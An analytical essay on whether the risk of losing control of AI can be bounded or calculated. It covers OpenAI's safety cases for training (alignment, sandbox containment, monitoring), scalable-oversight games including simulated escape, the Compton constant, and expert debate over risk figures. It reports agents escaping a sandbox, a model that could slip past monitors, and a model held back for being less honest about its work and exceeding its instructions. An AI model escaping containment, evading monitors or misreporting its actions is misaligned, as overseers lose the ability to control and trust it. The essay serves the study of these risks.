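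Critical cyber capability is also different from the ability to take over the world. The abilities closest to loss of control include acting alone over long periods, self-copying, undermining safeguards and deliberately doing badly on tests. In 2025 OpenAI listed all of these as research categories, meaning it was still working out how the harm would happen and how to test for it. The framework had no High or Critical threshold for them, so there was no defined level that a model could safely stay below.

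It did track AI's ability to improve AI, and there too the margin has narrowed. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release, one question was whether the model would "dramatically" accelerate Anthropic's research. METR had ten working days of access and used five tasks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Cotra, who had by then joined METR, as saying that METR's later report on Anthropic showed the company had probably already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Outsiders can't check that reading very well, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the report and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

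### What present systems still lack

An optimist doesn't need to show that AI is below every danger threshold, since a model can be dangerously good at hacking and still be far from able to take control and keep it. Doing that would probably require months of work without human correction, sound judgement in situations it wasn't trained for, and control over power stations and chip factories that people now run. The International AI Safety Report found in 2026 that current systems could not do this, and the newest measurements give that finding some support.

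METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that they struggled with open-ended tasks, Newsroom America reports.

Real work also seems harder for AI than test tasks are. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents finished 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. An agent that succeeds 35 percent of the time would complete five of the longer tasks in a row, about a week's work, once in 190 attempts. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the agents still have trouble with research judgement,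 planning experiments and producing reliable results. Work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people have to fix.

Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do. He points out that test designers favour tasks a computer can mark, and that real work is messier. He found that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents could finish 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted.

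This is the best evidence for a margin of safety, better than an appeal to the limits of computing, because it concerns abilities a takeover would plausibly need. But an agent that fails can often try again, and many copies can try at once, so the one in 190 would protect people only if a failed attempt led them to stop the agent. The margin is also shrinking. In March the same success rates at OpenAI were 23 percent and 13 percent. A sceptic who relies on present weaknesses has to keep checking that they remain, including in unreleased models.

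### Relying on safeguards

Once a developer can no longer show that a model is unable to do harm, it has to base its safety argument on control and trustworthiness instead. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed a way to do this for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training of their most advanced models. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unplanned complexity.

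The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the argument in three parts. Alignment training should make the model unlikely to attempt anything harmful. If it tries anyway, containment should keep it inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. If it starts to get out, monitoring should detect this and automatically pause the run before the model does damage.

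Each claim needs its own evidence. For alignment, developers would stop rewarding models that get a good score by exploiting a flaw in the task. They would also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and would have to stop training if the rate rose above a set level. They would hide the model's written reasoning from the automated graders, so that it doesn't learn to write what the graders score highly. For containment, they would use partly trained versions of the model to attack the sandbox to look for gaps. For monitoring, they would keep records that no agent can alter.

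The containment claim is still an inability argument, but a more modest one, because developers have to show only that the model can't beat these particular safeguards, not that it can't cause a catastrophe. That claim can also become false as models become more capable, and agents did escape OpenAI's sandbox in July. The three parts are not fully independent, because a model that is good at finding security flaws may also be good at avoiding the monitors. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's monitoring rules from August allow 30 minutes to raise an alert after a concern comes up and another 30 for staff to decide whether it is a false alarm, and software can do a great deal in that hour.

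But this does mean that an AI company can be wrong about what its model is able to do and still stop it. The collider physicists had no such second line of defence, so everything depended on showing that RHIC couldn't make a dangerous strangelet.

The September proposal covers only training. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also described a safety review before each later stage, from internal use to public release. During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring and keeps the model off the live internet. After release, the model needs more access to be useful, so safety depends more on its alignment.

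OpenAI has already held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done and more inclined to go beyond its instructions without asking. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a blog post that welcomed the decision, expressed doubt that the proposed safety cases would be enough but said that carrying them out in full would be "miles ahead of where we are today". OpenAI had released a successor, Astra 6.2, by late November, according to *AI #196*, a later post on the same blog.

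### A limit that people would set

If no natural limit keeps AI at a safe level, people could agree to set one. Around the start of December 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed common limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, with the limits able to rise as safety methods improve. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

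Such a cap would restore the inability argument through policy, but unlike the weakness of gravity, it would hold only while every developer complied. OpenAI left open who would enforce it. To measure whether a model is under the cap, OpenAI suggested combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. OpenAI has published its own figures, but it calculated them on internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

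## Can the probability of losing control of AI be calculated?

In May 2025, Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate the danger before releasing a superintelligent system, as physicists had done before the Trinity test. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) quotes him as saying "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". He wanted companies to calculate, as a percentage, the probability that humanity loses control of a superintelligent AI, which he called the Compton constant. He expected that if several companies calculated it and agreed, governments would find the political will for common safety rules.

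Tegmark told the newspaper that his own calculations gave a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The article includes no company's figure in response. Dario Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent, but that is a personal judgement, not the calculation Tegmark asked for.

Tegmark based the demand on ordinary safety regulation. The United States requires aircraft to have a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per flight hour, and nuclear reactors to have less than a one in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. In an online comment, he argued that it would be crazy to launch human-level AI without a numerical bound on the risk when much less dangerous machines need one. He wanted AI companies to be required to show that their systems are safe, as aircraft and drug makers are.

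Compton is an awkward model for calculating the probability of losing control of AI, because his figure of about three in a million had no known calculation behind it. The figure itself is also uncertain, since the Guardian reports it as one in three million and Tegmark's paper gives it as three in 100,000.

### Where 90 percent could come from

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) lists Tegmark as the last of its four authors. Its main text defines the Compton constant but does not put it at 90 percent, though it does include some failure rates close to 90 percent for a particular way of supervising AI.

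The idea is to have a weaker AI that people trust supervise a stronger one that they don't. The researchers tested this with four games between a guard and an opponent. In Mafia, players look for a hidden enemy among them, and in Debate, a judge decides which of two AI models is right. The other two involved finding flaws planted in code and preventing a simulated escape.

The researchers scored the players with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the guard's rating in a game is G and the opponent's is H, the guard's chance of winning is

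1 / (1 + 10<sup>(H − G)/400</sup>).

A guard has a 50 percent chance of winning against an opponent with the same rating, and a 9 percent chance against one rated 400 points higher. Engels and colleagues then compared each model's rating in a game with its general ability. They fitted straight lines to the results and used the lines to predict how well a guard would do against an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability.

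| Game | Supervision succeeds | Supervision fails |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Mafia | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Flaws in code | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% | 90.6% |

Even the result for Debate is not encouraging, because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

These predictions already allow for supervision in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose guards and opponents of equal general ability are evenly matched, and each point of general ability adds one point in the game. Supervising a system 400 points ahead succeeds 9 percent of the time in one stage and 6 percent in two. If the game instead gives guards a 400-point advantage, supervision succeeds 50 percent of the time in one stage and 58 percent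 in two. Adding stages therefore helps only when the task favours the guard.

### What the figure assumes

The 400-point gap is larger than any gap between the models listed in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the researchers' blog post about the paper. Those models had general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points. The post also predicts that supervision will almost always fail at a gap of about 1,000 points, a prediction that requires extending the lines much further.

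The link between computing power and AI performance is a better-tested trend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it has held while models grew about a millionfold, but calls it an observed regularity that could break down beyond current experience.

The general ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings measure intelligence imperfectly, since voters may reward a pleasant style. They assume that the result of one stage does not affect the next, and that neither side reaches a point where more intelligence stops helping.

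But the most important assumption is that the AI wants to escape supervision. The researchers instructed the opponents to play that part. A failure rate of 90 percent in such a game therefore corresponds to only one part of the probability of losing control:

P(loss of control) = P(the AI tries) × P(supervision fails if it tries) × P(people cannot recover if supervision fails).

Suppose the middle probability is 90 percent. If the chance that the AI tries is 10 percent and the chance that people cannot recover is 50 percent, the probability of losing control is 4.5 percent. If both of those chances are close to 100 percent, it is close to 90 percent. I made up the inputs for the first case, but the games provide no better ones. Someone who thinks training will make AI trustworthy and someone who expects it to seek power could accept every result in the paper and still reach probabilities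 that differ by a factor of 20.

Engels and colleagues call their games relatively simple and leave an estimate of the Compton constant to future work in more realistic settings. The 90 percent figure is therefore not comparable to the 1946 calculation about igniting the air. The physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger in that calculation, whereas nobody knows whether the assumptions about supervision make the danger from AI look larger or smaller than it is.

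### One risk or many

A Compton constant describes a single attempt to control a superintelligent system. If people take the same risk again and again, and one failure is permanent, the chance of keeping control shrinks each time. Engels and colleagues write it as

P(t) = (1 − p)<sup>t/τ</sup>,

where p is the Compton constant, t is the time that has passed and τ is the time between attempts. They call the time until this chance falls to one half the "control half-life". If people make one attempt a year, a Compton constant of 1 percent gives a half-life of 69 years, and 10 percent gives less than seven. At 90 percent, only a tenth of the original chance is left after the first attempt.

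The formula gives every attempt the same odds, although later attempts could be safer if a method of control has already worked, or more dangerous if each new system is more capable. It is still useful because it separates two ways to reduce the risk: making each attempt safer and making fewer attempts.

### Proving a bound inside a model

Some researchers would rather design AI systems whose risk people can bound from the start. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, proposed this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach needs three things: a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within that model. In a probabilistic version, the proof would establish that

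P(harm | M) ≤ ε.

Here M means that the model is accurate, harm means breaking the specification, and ε is the highest risk people are willing to accept.

This is a realistic aim for a machine with a narrow task. An engineer who wants to use AI in an insulin pump can model how insulin changes blood sugar, specify the lowest safe level and check that the pump keeps the patient's blood sugar above it. Even this model has to include exercise, missed meals and faulty sensors. An AI that writes software and corresponds with strangers would need a model of computer networks and of how people respond to what it writes. Specifying what counts as safe would also be hard, because nobody has a mathematical definition of harm to society.

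A proof can be flawless and still apply to the wrong world. If the model may be inaccurate, the argument-failure formula gives

P(harm) ≤ ε + P(M is false).

If there is a 1 percent chance that the model leaves out something important, the overall bound is about 1 percent, no matter how small engineers make ε. Lowering the bound therefore requires improving the model.

Bengio and colleagues tried to allow for uncertainty about the model in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). They wanted a guardrail that checks each action before an AI takes it. The guardrail would consider many theories of how the world works and rely on the most pessimistic one that is still plausible. In a simplified form, the bound is

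P(harm | a, T*) ≤ the largest P(harm | a, T) among the plausible theories T,

where a is the proposed action and T* is the true theory, which nobody knows. Suppose the guardrail gives one theory a 90 percent chance of being true, another 9 percent and a third 1 percent. They predict that an action will cause harm with probabilities of one in 1,000, one in 100 and one in two. The average risk, weighted by how likely each theory is, is about 0.7 percent. The cautious bound is 50 percent, because the third theory might be true, so the guardrail would block the action.

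The bound holds only if the true theory stays on the list. Probability theory gives some assurance that it will. If the guardrail initially gives the true theory a 1 percent chance, then with 99 percent confidence, evidence will never push it below one in 10,000, so the guardrail can safely drop theories below that level. But if the true theory started at one in a billion, the guardrail would have to keep theories down to one in 100 billion for the same confidence. Some of those would probably predict disaster from almost any action, so the guardrail would never let the AI do anything.

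The guarantee disappears if nobody included the true theory, which is the problem of unknown dangers in mathematical form. Bengio and colleagues present their results as a step towards a working guardrail and leave important problems open. A real system would have to approximate these probabilities with an AI model, which could be wrong.

### Borrowing from reactors and aircraft

Engineers can calculate the risk of a reactor accident before one happens. In probabilistic risk assessment, they list the events that could start an accident, follow each through the safety systems and multiply the probabilities. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the main cooling then fails one time in 100, and when it does, the backup fails one time in 100. The reactor would lose all cooling once in 10 million years. The calculation is credible because engineers have records of how often pipes break and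 pumps fail. They also have to consider events such as earthquakes that could disable both systems at once.

OpenAI's proposed safety case for training has a similar chain, with alignment, containment and monitoring as the barriers. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in one training run out of ten, gets through containment in one attempt out of 100 and avoids monitoring one time in 100. If the barriers were independent, the risk would be one in 100,000 per run. But they are not independent, because a model, unlike a pump, can look for weaknesses in the other barriers. If a model that gets through containment also avoids monitoring half the time, the risk is one in 2,000 per run, fifty times higher.

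The larger problem is finding the inputs for the calculation. Developers can measure how often monitoring catches misbehaviour they have planted, but a more capable model may misbehave in ways they did not think to plant.

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories that AI companies could use. They thought charts of accident sequences might be too simplistic on their own, because an AI catastrophe could also involve interacting economic and political events. They strongly recommended the Delphi technique, which combines experts' forecasts. It can produce a numerical estimate, but one based on judgement rather than a record of failures. They warned that these methods would not be enough, and that companies also needed to test models for dangerous abilities.

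People disagree about whether a risk assessment can produce a meaningful probability, but hardly anyone objects to doing one. In a survey of 51 experts, 98 percent agreed that companies should assess the risk before releasing a system.

Calculated or official figures can also be badly wrong in established industries. Price (2023) recalls in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that NASA's managers aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle. After the *Challenger* disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about one in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, which is closer to the engineers' figure.

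### Words instead of numbers

Developers have often described the danger in words rather than numbers. In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the work people gave them. Anthropic judged the risk that such sabotage would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe to be very low but not completely negligible. OpenAI defines its High and Critical levels by what a model could do, not by a probability.

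Calling a risk "very low" is honest if a company has no sound way to calculate a number, but it doesn't tell outsiders what risk the company has accepted. The phrase could mean one in 1,000 to one person and one in a million to another.

Stating a probability as a number doesn't guarantee that people will understand it either. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15 percent. A company could avoid some of the confusion by giving a range with the evidence behind it and saying whether the range is a bound or a best guess. Posner's treatment of the RHIC figures shows why the distinction between a bound and a best guess matters.

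### No track record and no tested theory

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore such figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past frequencies, a theory or personal judgement.

Insurers price car insurance using the accident rates of similar drivers, but there are no similar cases for extinction by AI. Forecasters have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. Counting the deaths AI has already caused doesn't help either. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that this would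 probably give a very low risk of extinction, but for current technology rather than the systems people fear.

Scientists estimate how often a huge asteroid strikes Earth by combining past frequencies with theory. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Scientists have no comparable theory for AI. Some forecasters estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computing as a brain, but even a correct date would not show whether people could control it.

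Estimates of the probability therefore rest on judgement, and they vary widely. In a 2022 tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Few participants changed their minds, although they had months to persuade one another.

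Forecasters usually earn trust through their record, but Narayanan and Kapoor show that a record is little evidence of how well someone forecasts rare events. Two forecasters could both know the true probability of every event, with one always reporting it and the other never giving a figure below 1 percent. The first is better, but showing this reliably would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. So a forecaster who says 1 percent when the true probability is one in a million could have an excellent record.

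More elaborate arithmetic doesn't solve the problem. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a 2022 prize contest, Bates calculated a 1.6 percent risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. He argued that averages are misleading when the inputs are uncertain by several powers of ten, and preferred to say that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 percent. But the overall risk could still be much higher. If there is a 51 percent chance that the risk is 1 percent and a 49 percent chance that it is 20 percent, the probability of catastrophe is about 10 percent. Calculating expected deaths requires this average, even if it looks misleading.

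### Can governments do without the numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept in principle the Bayesian view that a probability can express how strongly someone believes something, even about an event that happens only once. They object that estimates of AI risk have too little evidence behind them to justify government policy. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast episode, misses this point when it accuses them of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning.

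Price's better answer is that people who manage risks often have to work with rough, disputed probabilities drawn from experts' judgement. A government that does nothing while it waits for reliable ones has still chosen a policy. NASA had to decide whether to launch *Challenger* although nobody had run large trials of its seals in the cold.

The two sides also disagree about who has to prove their case. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who want to restrict AI, because a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Price puts it on those who want to set the danger aside, because wrongly ignoring it would do so much harm. He compares an emergency room, which treats many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, with a criminal court, which lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Regulating AI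 partly resembles both, since acting on a false alarm would restrict people's freedom and ignoring a real danger could kill them. More accurate forecasts would help, but people would still have to decide how to weigh these two mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism applies equally to anyone who calls the risk negligible. Without past frequencies or a tested theory to support it, an estimate of one in a million is as unjustified as one of 10 percent. The collider reviewers had both kinds of evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor write that Khan's 15 percent is about a thousand times what they would call optimistic, which puts the optimistic figure at roughly one in 7,000. They don't offer this as an estimate, and by their own argument nobody could justify it as one.

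Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on their essay asked how they could know this if such risks are too uncertain to forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the same reader asked whether those policies should also help if the risk is high.

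Another reader raised a problem for Tegmark's proposal. Scientists can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike by assuming that nobody tries to prevent it. AI has no such baseline, because people create the danger themselves, and companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. Unlike a constant of nature, the Compton constant therefore depends on which system people build, what safeguards they use and how soon they release it, so a company could give a meaningful figure only for a particular system under stated conditions.
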